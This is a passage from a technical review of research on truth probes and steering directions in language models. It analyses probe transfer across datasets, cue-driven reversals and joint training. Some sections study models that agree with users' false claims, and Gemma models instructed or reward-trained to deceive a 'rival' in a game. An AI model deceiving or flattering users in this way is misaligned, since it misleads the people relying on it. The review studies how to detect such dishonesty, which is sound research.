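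Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, using one general direction and 14 specific ones. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the specific directions made the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one, and the general direction made it about 7% less probable. The specific directions mostly made wrong answers less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but raised the wrong one more.

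These effects were small, and smallest on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. Where it was most confident in the right answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. Steering therefore strengthened or weakened knowledge the model already had, and did not generally correct its mistakes. The paper doesn't compare these changes with those from random directions of the same size, a comparison that would matter for an effect as small as 0.05.

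The comparison also favoured the specific directions because several of them, like the test questions, came from datasets of plain facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The result may therefore show only that a direction works best on material like its training data. The researchers would need to test the specific directions on other tasks, including sycophancy, to show that they steer better in general.

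### A larger effect on TruthfulQA

Cho and colleagues found a larger effect with a direction trained on a single dataset, using 200 TruthfulQA questions. They added the direction at every token while Qwen2-7B answered the other 617. The model's error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest steering away from correctness, and 52% with the strongest steering towards it. The paper's 9.1-point effect is the difference between the two steered rates, so the improvement over the unsteered model was only about four points.

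The same experiment on five other models gave the results below. Each number is the fall in the error rate, in percentage points, between the two extremes.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Direction perpendicular to the learned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
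| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The evidence that the learned direction matters is clearest in the two Qwen models. In Gemma, both control directions changed the error rate more than the learned direction did, but they moved it the opposite way.

The scoring method is a bigger problem. It counted an answer as correct if the answer shared more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. "No" and "nothing" are much more common in the correct answers, so a direction that made the model deny things more often could lower the measured error rate without making the model better at telling true from false. In a separate check on 300 questions, Cho and colleagues found that this scoring rule and a language-model judge often disagreed about which answers were correct.

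The two papers don't contradict each other outright. Under the spectrum hypothesis, the direction from TruthfulQA is narrow, and Cho and colleagues tested it on more TruthfulQA questions. Ying and colleagues would expect that a narrow direction can steer its own kind of task. The studies also used different measurements, since one compared the probabilities of two supplied answers and the other scored answers the model wrote.

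Neither study settles whether a general truth direction affects behaviour. Cho and colleagues did not steer with a jointly trained direction, and they say they have not tested whether steering's effect carries over to other datasets. Ying and colleagues tested a general direction, but only on factual questions, and they did not show that any direction changes what the model writes.

### A better reading can be a weaker lever

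*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) compared a narrow and a broad direction under more controlled conditions. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. Jayabahu trained one probe for the secret value only on conversations with allies, and another on conversations with allies and rivals.

The broadly trained probe read the true value almost perfectly when the model was lying to rivals, but it was generally worse for steering than the narrow probe. In a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals, Jayabahu pushed the layer 32 activations forward and backward along each probe's direction and counted how often the model told rivals the truth when the value was 1. This share ranged from 16% to 93% with the narrow direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the broad one. In another version, which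 had learned to deceive through rewards, steering with the broad direction produced at most two truthful answers in 1,000.

The narrow direction probably steers better because, in conversations with allies, the truth always matches the answer the model is about to give. The narrow probe may have learned to detect that planned answer, and changing it would strongly affect the model's output. Adding conversations with rivals forces the probe to separate the truth from the planned answer. The two directions steered about equally well at layers 8 and 16, where they were almost identical. The narrow direction steered better at layers 24 and 32, after the two had diverged, but neither had much effect at layer 40.

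Jayabahu warns that the result doesn't show whether the pushes change a representation of truth or just favour one of the two answers. The game's prompt also contains the secret value, so the model doesn't have to recall a fact. But the result does show that a direction's accuracy as a probe is a poor guide to how strongly it steers the model, and that broader training can improve accuracy while weakening steering.

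### Judgements are easier to change than facts

The effect of steering may depend as much on the kind of output as on how general the direction is. Marks and Tegmark found strong effects on a task where the model only had to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also steered along difference-of-means directions and reversed the models' true-or-false labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen. Its results use the layer and strength that worked best for each model and dataset, so they show the most that steering can do.

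*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that a single direction could control whether a model opened its reply with a refusal, but a correctness direction gave no comparable control over whether its answer was correct. Pushing the model either way along the correctness direction had similar effects, and the few answers that changed were mostly the same handful of borderline cases. The paper's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but a correct answer requires a particular fact, which pushing along one direction can't supply.

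A direction can also fail when the model has the fact. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B did not give a true answer it had. A probe separated true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but deleting its direction restored none of the true answers. Deleting a direction tied to the specific false word restored 11. The probe's direction carried real information about truth, but the false answers depended on something else.

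### Shared components with different directions

A model could also use the same components for several kinds of truth while representing them along different directions. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for shared components by ranking the attention heads in each of twelve models, first by how much their output changed between true and false statements, then by how much it changed when a user proposed a wrong answer instead of a right one. Across the models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings, with a median of 67%.

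Setting the shared heads' output to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with users' false claims from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy in judging isolated facts (69% to 70%). So the heads affect whether the model agrees with a user's mistake, but they are hard to describe as the source of its ability to tell true from false, since it can judge facts without them.

The heads' directions were related but not identical. Across six models, the cosine between the overall directions for factual falsehood and for a user's wrong answer ranged from 0.44 to 0.73. A third task, agreeing with opinions on questions that have no correct answer, used many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular. The spectrum hypothesis predicts this sort of overlap. A probe may therefore fail to transfer between two tasks even if they share components.

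Pandey also reports better transfer between sycophancy and factual statements than Ying and colleagues found. A probe trained on users' right and wrong suggestions scored 0.83 on factual statements in Gemma-2-2B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey attributes the better transfer to the difference-of-means method, arguing that it keeps the signal the tasks share, while ordinary probes pick up signals specific to one task. But the paper's appendix describes the probes behind these scores as ordinary logistic regression on the full activations, so the method can't fully explain the better transfer.

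A simpler explanation is that the two papers label different things. Pandey labels each prompt by whether the user's suggestion is wrong, which is close to asking whether a statement is false. Ying and colleagues label each reply by whether the model gave up its own earlier answer. A probe could do well on the first task and still fail on the second, even though both papers call their data sycophancy.

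## How a probe can be right on one dataset and reversed on another

A probe that has learned nothing useful about a new dataset should score close to 0.5, so a reversed ranking like the 0.181 on HaluEval needs another explanation. A small example with one truth signal and one surface cue can produce such a reversal and show when a second training dataset would remove it.

### One truth signal and one cue

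Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first encoding truth and the second encoding a surface cue such as answer length. Within each class (true or false), each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation 1. Let Δ be the average activation of true items minus that of false items. In dataset A, Δ is (1, 2), so true items average one unit higher on truth and two units higher on the cue.

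A probe w gives the item h the score w·h. If we draw one true item and one false item at random, the gap between their scores averages w·Δ and has a variance of 2w·w. AUROC is the chance that the gap is positive:

AUROC = Φ(w·Δ / √(2w·w))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Because the noise is equal in both coordinates, the best probe for a dataset points along that dataset's own Δ. For A this is (1, 2), which gives Φ(5/√10) = Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94.

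Dataset B has the same truth signal, but the cue's sign is reversed, so Δ is (1, −2). When we apply A's probe to B, truth adds 1 to the average gap and the cue subtracts 4, so the AUROC is Φ(−3/√10), or about 0.17. B's own probe, (1, −2), has an AUROC of 0.94.

If we pool equal numbers of items from A and B, the cue cancels and the best direction is (1, 0). The last column of the table adds a third dataset that has the truth signal but no cue.

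| Probe | Scored on A | Scored on B | Scored on a set with no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A: (1, 2) | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Trained on B: (1, −2) | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Trained on both: (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A researcher could not detect this problem from dataset A alone. The probe that uses only truth gets a lower score there (0.76) than the probe that fails on B, so anyone who picks probes by their in-domain score will pick the one that fails on B.

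### Why some probes fall to chance and others reverse

A's probe reverses the ranking on B when the cue changes sides and the product of the two datasets' cues is larger in magnitude than the product of their truth signals. B's cue can therefore be much weaker than A's and still cause a reversal. Since A's probe gives the cue twice the weight of truth, any opposite cue larger than 0.5 is enough.

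A classifier that reads only cues has no truth signal to counteract them when they mislead. Namjoo and colleagues trained their six-feature classifier on the full TruthfulQA and ran it on their test set with reversed cues. It got all 131 pairs wrong, and did so again after training on the cleaned version of TruthfulQA. A faint cue in the training data can set the sign of a weight just as a strong one does, and the exaggerated cues in the test answers, such as two or three negations in each incorrect one, then lead the classifier to the wrong choice.

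Noise in the probe's weights cannot reverse the probe. Extra weight on coordinates that encode neither truth nor a cue increases w·w but leaves w·Δ unchanged, which moves AUROC towards 0.5 from either side but never past it.

Some poor transfer looks like noise of this kind. Cho and colleagues trained one probe on TruthfulQA using all 3,584 coordinates of Qwen2-7B's activations, and another using only the five directions that vary most closely with the TruthfulQA labels. With the smaller probe, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ, from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER. The smaller probe wasn't trained on any data from those benchmarks, so the gain came from dropping weights that didn't help.

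Conflicting cues can also make a probe score exactly at chance on another dataset. Suppose Δ is (1, 1) in one dataset and (1, −1) in another. Each dataset's own probe scores 0.84, but the two probes are perpendicular and each scores 0.50 on the other dataset. The first coordinate alone scores 0.76 on both. Two datasets can therefore share a truth direction even when their probes are perpendicular and transfer at chance.

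In 2023, Marks and Tegmark described a case in which one feature correlates with truth in two datasets, while another correlates with truth in the first but with falsehood in the second. Their example of the reversing feature was close association, as between Beijing and China, which correlates with truth in plain statements about cities and with falsehood in negated ones. They expected plots to show true and false statements separating in the same direction in both datasets if the shared feature varied most, in opposite directions if the reversing feature did, and along different axes if both were strong. The polarity direction that Bürger and colleagues later measured behaves like the reversing feature.

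### What a second training dataset changes

Joint training helps in the example because the cues in A and B conflict. It would not help if B had the same cue as A. Training on ten datasets that each have a Δ of (1, 2) still gives the direction (1, 2), and the probe still scores 0.17 on a dataset with the opposite cue. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of Liu and colleagues' datasets, so those datasets could share a cue.

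The proportions also matter, as they did for negated statements. If B supplies only a quarter of the pooled items, the difference of means is (1, 1), which scores 0.93 on A and 0.31 on B. This probe usually ranks B's true items above its false ones only if B supplies more than 37.5% of the pool.

Joint training can also lower in-domain accuracy, here from 0.94 to 0.76 on both A and B. The lost accuracy came from the cue, so the lower score better predicts performance on other datasets. A researcher who sees only the in-domain scores could wrongly conclude that joint training made the probe worse.

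Real experiments have found a much smaller drop in performance. The joint probes of Azizian and colleagues and of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* lost little or nothing on their training datasets. With thousands of coordinates, a probe can use A's cue along one direction and B's cue along another. It has to drop a cue only if that cue indicates truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. A joint probe that loses nothing on its training datasets may have kept all their cues, so those scores can't show that joint training removed them.

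### The reversal on HaluEval

The clearest published reversal is between TruthfulQA and HaluEval. Cho and colleagues report both kinds of score for six models:

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA, scored on HaluEval | Trained and scored on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.181 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.215 | 0.985 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.237 | 0.984 |
| GPT-2 | 0.266 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.325 | 0.986 |
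| GPT-2-Large | 0.472 | 0.982 |

The same TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.48 and 0.76 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, so the strong reversal is specific to HaluEval. It is also stable across random seeds, with scores varying by at most about 0.03.

Cho and colleagues point out that the cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions has a magnitude of only 0.08, and describe the correctness direction as present on HaluEval but "pointed elsewhere". The small cosine explains why the TruthfulQA probe is not useful on HaluEval, but not why it is reversed. If two directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is equal in all directions, the probe should score close to 0.5.

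The two-coordinate example lets us say how close. When the noise is equal and each dataset's probe points along its own Δ, the formula for AUROC becomes

AUROC on the new dataset = Φ(cos × z)

where cos is the cosine between the two probes and Φ(z) is the score of the new dataset's own probe. For A and B, the cosine is −0.6 and z is 1.58, which gives 0.17 again. For Llama-3.2-1B on HaluEval, z is about 2.4. A cosine of 0.08 in either direction would put the transferred score between 0.42 and 0.58. A score of 0.18 would require a cosine of about −0.38. Only GPT-2-Large's score is in the range that near-orthogonality predicts.

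The probes must therefore differ more than their cosine similarity suggests. A plausible cause is a cue that accompanies true answers in one dataset and false answers in the other. Cho and colleagues note that HaluEval's items are structured differently from TruthfulQA's, but they didn't test which difference causes the reversal, so any explanation based on particular cues is an inference.

Answer length is the most obvious possible cause of a reversal, because HaluEval's correct answers are far shorter than its invented ones, while TruthfulQA's correct answers are slightly longer than its incorrect ones. By a rough calculation, which treats length and truth as independent coordinates with equal noise, length could reverse the ranking only if the truth signal on HaluEval were weak. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, which is a difference of 0.14 between the classes in the units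 of the example. The wording features' 0.97 on HaluEval is a difference of about 2.7. To reverse the ranking, the product of these two differences, 0.39, would have to exceed the product of the truth signals on the two datasets. If the rest of a probe's 0.93 on TruthfulQA comes from truth, its truth signal there is about 2.1, so the signal on HaluEval would have to be below 0.19, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.55. That is plausible for GPT-2, but less so for Qwen2-7B.

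Negation is an even less likely cause of the reversal. It is the strongest known cue to the labels on TruthfulQA, but negation and hedging together barely predict the labels on HaluEval, so relying on negation would hardly reverse a probe's predictions there.

Another possible cause is how expected an answer is. TruthfulQA's incorrect answers are often popular sayings, so its correct answers may be less expected. In HaluEval, the passage supports the correct answer, which may make that answer more expected. A probe trained on TruthfulQA that partly tracks how unexpected an answer is would then rank HaluEval's answers backwards, much as Marks and Tegmark's probability probes did with negated statements.

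The GPT-2 results also suggest that the reversal depends more on features of the text than on whether the answers are true. Probes on the two smaller GPT-2 models reverse about as strongly as those on Qwen2-7B, although these models could probably answer few of HaluEval's questions correctly.

### Two ways to compare probes

The ordinary cosine treats every coordinate equally, although activations hardly vary along most directions. Ying and colleagues therefore use a version weighted by the covariance of the target dataset's activations, Σ, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine:

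cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores across the items in the target dataset, so it reflects how the probes behave on real activations. The ordinary cosine compares only their weights.

The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them. For the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10), the ordinary cosine is

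(1 − 100) / 101 ≈ −0.98

The weighted cosine multiplies the second coordinate's terms by its variance, 0.0001:

(1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ +0.98

The two probes give almost the same score to every item because their large weights fall on a coordinate that hardly varies. Changing these weights has so little effect on the scores that training does little to determine them. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied effectively vary along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ almost arbitrarily along the thousands of other dimensions and still agree on every label.

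Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues also simulated five kinds of data with 500 to 1,000 dimensions. The weighted cosine's R² was at least 0.957 in each, while the ordinary cosine's ranged from 0.012 to 0.553.

The high R² of 0.98 probably follows largely from how the cosine is defined. The target dataset's own probe is nearly perfect in these experiments, so its scores can nearly stand in for the labels. A second probe whose scores correlate strongly with them will also mostly rank true statements above false ones, and one with a strong negative correlation will mostly do the reverse. The equation with Φ(cos × z) holds exactly for any covariance if both classes have the same normally distributed noise, the target's own probe is the best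 linear one, and the cosine uses the covariance within each class. Ying and colleagues instead use the full covariance, which also includes the difference between the classes, and they leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

The weighted cosine is also of limited use for predicting transfer in advance, because computing it requires activations from the target dataset and a probe trained on that dataset's labels. Anyone who has both can measure the transfer directly. The weighted cosine does help explain why a probe failed or succeeded.

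As an explanation, it has one clear advantage over the ordinary cosine, in that it can differ between the two directions of transfer, since Σ comes from the target dataset.

### What is left of the orthogonality argument

Azizian and colleagues argued for separate truth directions largely because the ordinary cosines between probes were low and had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer. Ying and colleagues attribute the moderate correlation to the choice of measure. If they are right, a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence that two probes disagree. The small overlap between sparse probes has a similar weakness, because it also compares the probes' weights instead of their scores.

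However, the drops in AUROC, such as the one from trivia to mathematics, don't depend on any cosine. If the weighted cosine tracks transfer as closely in those seven tasks as it does in Ying's datasets, the pairs that transferred poorly would have low weighted cosines too. The new measure therefore undermines one argument for separate directions, but some probes still transferred poorly.

Azizian and colleagues also inferred that the seven specialised probes were nearly orthogonal because adding them together worked, reasoning that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. In the two-coordinate example, however, adding A's probe to B's gives (2, 0), the same direction as joint training, even though the cosine between the two probes is −0.6. For difference-of-means probes on balanced datasets of equal size, the joint direction is always the average of the separate ones,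 whatever the angles between them. The small loss compared with specialised probes is better evidence that the tasks' signals rarely conflict.

In their most direct test, Azizian and colleagues built a probe for each task as a weighted sum of the probes for the other six. They chose the best weights using the target task's labels, but the sum still did worse than a probe trained freely on that task. Each task therefore has a useful signal outside the other six directions, though the tasks may still have a signal in common. In the two-coordinate example, the shared truth direction scores 0.76 on a dataset whose own probe scores 0.94, so we should expect a shortfall whenever a dataset adds its own cue.

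## Does joint training help on a dataset it never saw?

A probe is most useful on text that nobody has labelled, so the most important test of joint training is a dataset left out of training. Cho and colleagues trained probes on three benchmarks at once and found that they did much better on a fourth than probes trained on TruthfulQA alone. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and found that performance still dropped substantially on the seventh. These results seem to conflict partly because the two groups compared their probes with different baselines. They also used different kinds of answers, which probably matters too.

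### Large gains on supplied answers

Cho and colleagues first trained a probe on TruthfulQA and scored it on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They then left out each of those three in turn and trained on three other datasets, presumably TruthfulQA and the remaining two, though the paper doesn't list them for each test. All the answers came from the benchmarks, and the probes used only the five directions that vary most closely with the labels.

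The table gives the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The last column is for probes trained on each of those datasets separately, using eight directions.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets | Trained on the test dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |
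| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |

Joint training raised the average for all five instruction-tuned models, by 0.11 to 0.41. In Qwen2-7B, it worked nearly as well as training on the test datasets themselves. The three GPT-2 models, which are small and have no instruction tuning, gained about 0.05 or less.

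Mistral-7B's gain is the largest but also the least certain. Its scores on new datasets had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across random seeds, so its starting score of 0.394 may be low partly by chance.

The size of the gains also depends on which of the paper's scores we use as the baseline. An appendix lists separate scores for six models' TruthfulQA probes, and the averages of those scores differ from the averages above.

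| Model | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER | Average of these three | Average in the table above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.676 | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.693 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.607 | 0.574 | 0.759 | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.611 | 0.604 | 0.679 | 0.631 | 0.621 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.541 | 0.522 | 0.612 | 0.558 | 0.509 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.624 | 0.558 | 0.501 |
| GPT-2 | 0.542 | 0.480 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.500 |

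With the appendix's figures, the gain from joint training falls from 0.32 to 0.20 for Qwen2-1.5B, and GPT-2-Medium does slightly worse after joint training. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B still improve clearly.

The benefit was uneven across datasets. On SciQ and CommonsenseQA, the gains were 31 and 28 points for Qwen2-7B, 42 and 33 for Mistral-7B, and 24 and 23 for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper doesn't give the matching figures for FEVER, but we can work them out, because the overall gain is the average of all three. For Llama-3.2-3B, the overall gain was 15.0 points, so the change on FEVER was

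3 × 15.0 − 24 − 23 = −2

Joint training therefore seems to have slightly lowered this model's score on FEVER. The same calculation gives a rise of about 15 points for Qwen2-7B and 49 for Mistral-7B. FEVER consists of claims, while the other datasets pair questions with answers, which may be why joint training helped less on FEVER in two of the three models.

Cho and colleagues excluded HaluEval from the averages because its items have a different structure and TruthfulQA probes score below chance on it. The exclusion is reasonable for summarising ordinary question answering, but it removes the dataset on which those probes did worst. The paper gives no joint-training score for HaluEval, so we can't tell whether joint training would correct a reversed ranking on a new dataset.

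Shared wording cues are unlikely to explain most of the gains. GPT-2's activations also encode the wording of each answer, and its probes score about 0.8 when trained and tested on FEVER. If the benchmarks shared strong wording cues, joint training should have helped GPT-2's probes too.

### More datasets, or a better one?

TruthfulQA may be an unusually poor dataset to train a probe on by itself, because it focuses on misconceptions and has a strong negation cue. SciQ and CommonsenseQA are more alike, since both have plausible wrong options, so a probe trained on only one of them might work well on the other. Cho and colleagues compare joint training only with training on TruthfulQA, so their gains could come from adding a more suitable dataset rather than from combining datasets.

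Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, made the missing comparison on other datasets. They labelled Llama2-7B's and Mistral-7B's own answers and trained random forests (classifiers that average many decision trees) on the activations of one middle layer. Three of their datasets were multiple-choice: MMLU, the reading test RACE, and SWAG, where the model picks what happens next. The other three had short answers: TriviaQA, the reading test SQuAD, and Winogrande, where the model works out what an ambiguous word refers to. For each test dataset, they trained on the other two in its group, separately and together. The table shows AUROC for Llama2-7B.

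| Tested on | Better single dataset | Worse single dataset | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.663 (RACE) | 0.547 (SWAG) | 0.682 |
| RACE | 0.671 (MMLU) | 0.520 (SWAG) | 0.684 |
| SWAG | 0.547 (MMLU) | 0.534 (RACE) | 0.548 |
| TriviaQA | 0.669 (SQuAD) | 0.565 (Winogrande) | 0.659 |
| SQuAD | 0.733 (TriviaQA) | 0.571 (Winogrande) | 0.735 |
| Winogrande | 0.553 (SQuAD) | 0.549 (TriviaQA) | 0.569 |

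Across both models, probes trained on both datasets scored on average about 0.09 higher than probes trained on the worse dataset alone, and almost the same as probes trained on the better dataset alone. The difference from the better dataset ranged from −0.036 to +0.019.

So joint training rarely beat training on the better dataset alone, but it protected against picking the worse one. That protection is useful because researchers can't tell which dataset is better without labels from the new dataset. The results give little support to the idea that combining datasets reveals a shared direction that neither reveals alone. Two datasets may be too few for that, since accuracy generally kept rising as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks to 14.

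### Poor results on the model's own answers

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each task in turn. It always did substantially worse than a probe trained on the left-out task. Adding that task to the training data nearly closed the gap.

They also checked whether a linear probe was too limited. They built a mixture of 16 expert probes, each a small two-layer neural network, with a gate that selects experts based on the activation. In principle, one expert could specialise in recalled facts and another in arithmetic. They trained the mixture on six tasks and tuned its settings, such as the learning rate, on validation data from those six. On the seventh task, it did about as well as a linear probe with the same training data. Even when they chose the settings that worked best on the seventh task, which no real user could do, the mixture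 did worse than a linear probe trained on that task.

The extra flexibility probably didn't help because the gate can only choose among experts trained on the other six tasks. If none of them learned a signal that works on biology questions, choosing among them won't help.

A later experiment also found poor transfer to biology. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained detectors on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions together, then tested them on the biology dataset BioASQ. One of their baselines was a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, applied to the end of the answer. Across four models, it scored between 0.55 and 0.64 on BioASQ, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 when they trained it on BioASQ itself.

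### Why the results differ

The table compares the two conflicting experiments with the earlier left-out test by Liu and colleagues.

| | Cho and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | supplied | the model's own | supplied |
| Training datasets | 3 | 6 | 41 |
| Left-out data | a similar question set, or claims | from general knowledge to biology and mathematics | three whole types of task |
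| Input to the probe | one layer, usually near or past the middle, reduced to 5 directions | the last layer, or three quarters of the way up, all coordinates | selected attention heads from several layers |
| Main baseline | probe trained on TruthfulQA | probe trained on the left-out task | asking the model |
| Result | AUROC up by 0.11 to 0.41 in instruction-tuned models | AUROC substantially lower on every task | about 70% accuracy, compared with 65% |

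The choice of baseline explains part of the conflict. In Llama-3.2-3B, the jointly trained probes averaged 0.80, which is 0.15 above the TruthfulQA probe but 0.10 below probes trained on the test datasets. Joint training did worse than this second baseline in all five instruction-tuned models, by between 0.03 and 0.14. The logistic regression probe of Liu and colleagues also lost about 10 points of accuracy when its training data excluded the test dataset and others like it. All three groups therefore found that a jointly trained probe does worse than one whose training data includes the target dataset, but the size of the gap remains in dispute.

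The source of the answers could affect that size. Cho and colleagues ran a small check with Qwen2-7B on CommonsenseQA, where each answer was a single letter, so they could mark the model's own answers exactly. Their detector scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own, both on this dataset. A likely reason is that the model would reject many of the supplied wrong answers, whereas it chose its own wrong answers.

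Harder answers alone would not explain the conflict, though, because they should also lower the score of a probe trained on the target task. The type of answer can explain it only if it weakens transfer more than in-domain performance. This might happen with the model's own answers, because only then can a probe use the question to predict whether the answer is wrong. A probe that learns which questions the model tends to get wrong in one dataset may find that useless on another.

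The distance between tasks is a weaker explanation. Azizian and colleagues saw performance drop even on general-knowledge tasks, although the training data still included similar tasks. Liu and colleagues left whole types of task out of training and still found a benefit from joint training. The number of datasets also can't explain why three worked better than six.

The probe itself may matter more. Reducing the activations to five directions helped Qwen2-7B's TruthfulQA probe transfer, but Azizian and colleagues kept all the coordinates. They got similar results at both layers they tried, though neither was near the middle of the model.

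Each of these experiments changes more than one factor. A simple first step would be to test Cho and colleagues' jointly trained probes on the same models' own answers to the left-out questions.

### Accepting fewer answers

If a probe is unreliable on new tasks, its users can set a stricter cutoff and accept only the answers it scores highest. Azizian and colleagues tried this with conformal prediction, a way of choosing a cutoff that limits the rate of a particular error. They wanted the probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers, so they needed a cutoff τ such that

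P(score > τ | the answer is wrong) ≤ 0.3

The standard method sets aside some wrong answers from the training tasks and uses their scores to set a cutoff. With 99 of them, the cutoff would be the 70th lowest score. A new wrong answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 gaps around those scores, and 30 of the gaps lie above the cutoff, so it has a 30% chance of scoring above the cutoff. This guarantee depends on new wrong answers being like the ones set aside, which may not be true of a new task.

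They also tried a version designed for several tasks, which aims to keep the error rate below the limit on most new tasks, not just on average. The table shows the results on held-out tasks.

| Cutoff | Share of wrong answers accepted | 80th percentile of that share | Share of right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

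With the default cutoff, the probe accepted more than two thirds of wrong answers in about a fifth of the tests. The standard conformal cutoff improved both averages, probably because the default was too low for some tasks and too high for others, but it still exceeded the 30% limit on some tasks. The multi-task version mostly stayed within the limit, but it rejected about three quarters of the right answers.

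If half of a model's answers are right, then by these averages about 60% of the accepted answers would be right with the default cutoff, 69% with the standard conformal one and 73% with the multi-task one. Moving from the standard conformal cutoff to the multi-task one therefore loses more than half of the right answers for a gain of about four points. Changing the cutoff can't do much better, because it doesn't change how the probe ranks the answers.

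### The costs of joint training

Joint training reduces accuracy only slightly on the datasets in the mix, as the seven-task probe showed, but it needs more labelling. Researchers who use a model's own answers have to generate and label a new set for each model, while supplied answers can be reused for any model. Liu and colleagues found that ten examples per dataset were nearly enough, so most of the work may be in finding varied datasets.

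When the application is known in advance, labelling some of its data may be a better use of effort than joint training on other datasets. In Qwen2-7B, a detector fitted to 50 labelled TruthfulQA answers scored 0.83 on other TruthfulQA questions, and one fitted to 100 scored 0.87. After joint training, detectors for four of the five instruction-tuned models scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on left-out datasets. The comparison is loose because the test datasets differ, but it suggests that a few dozen relevant labels can help as much as training on several other datasets.

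*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives further evidence for labelling relevant data, though on a related problem. Its probes predict whether a response contains anything that the supplied passages don't support, not whether the response is true. They use the activations of a separate model that is given the passages, the question and the finished response. Probes trained on 15,090 labelled responses of the same kind as the test data scored 0.88 to 0.89, while probes trained on at least 100,000 question-and-answer items without passages scored only 0.64 to 0.72. The second group also used a different layer and compressed models, among other changes, so the kind of data doesn't account for the whole gap.

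The same probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions without training on them, while probes trained on TruthfulQA did worse than guessing. The same probes may have done better partly because HaluEval's labels, like those used by Rathmayr and colleagues, depend largely on the supplied passage. Answer length may also have helped, since it is a strong cue in HaluEval and scored 0.71 by itself on the question-answering part of the other test set. On HaluEval's summaries, the probes scored only 0.64 to 0.70, although their training data included summaries.

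Adding a similar dataset to the training data can even make a probe less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested probes on each of two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, first with no summaries in the training data and then with the other set added. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | XSum: no summaries | XSum: CNN/DailyMail added | CNN/DailyMail: no summaries | CNN/DailyMail: XSum added |
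|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Difference of means | 75.8 | 67.7 | 71.4 | 73.2 |
| Finetuning the whole model | 78.7 | 58.2 | 85.7 | 95.8 |

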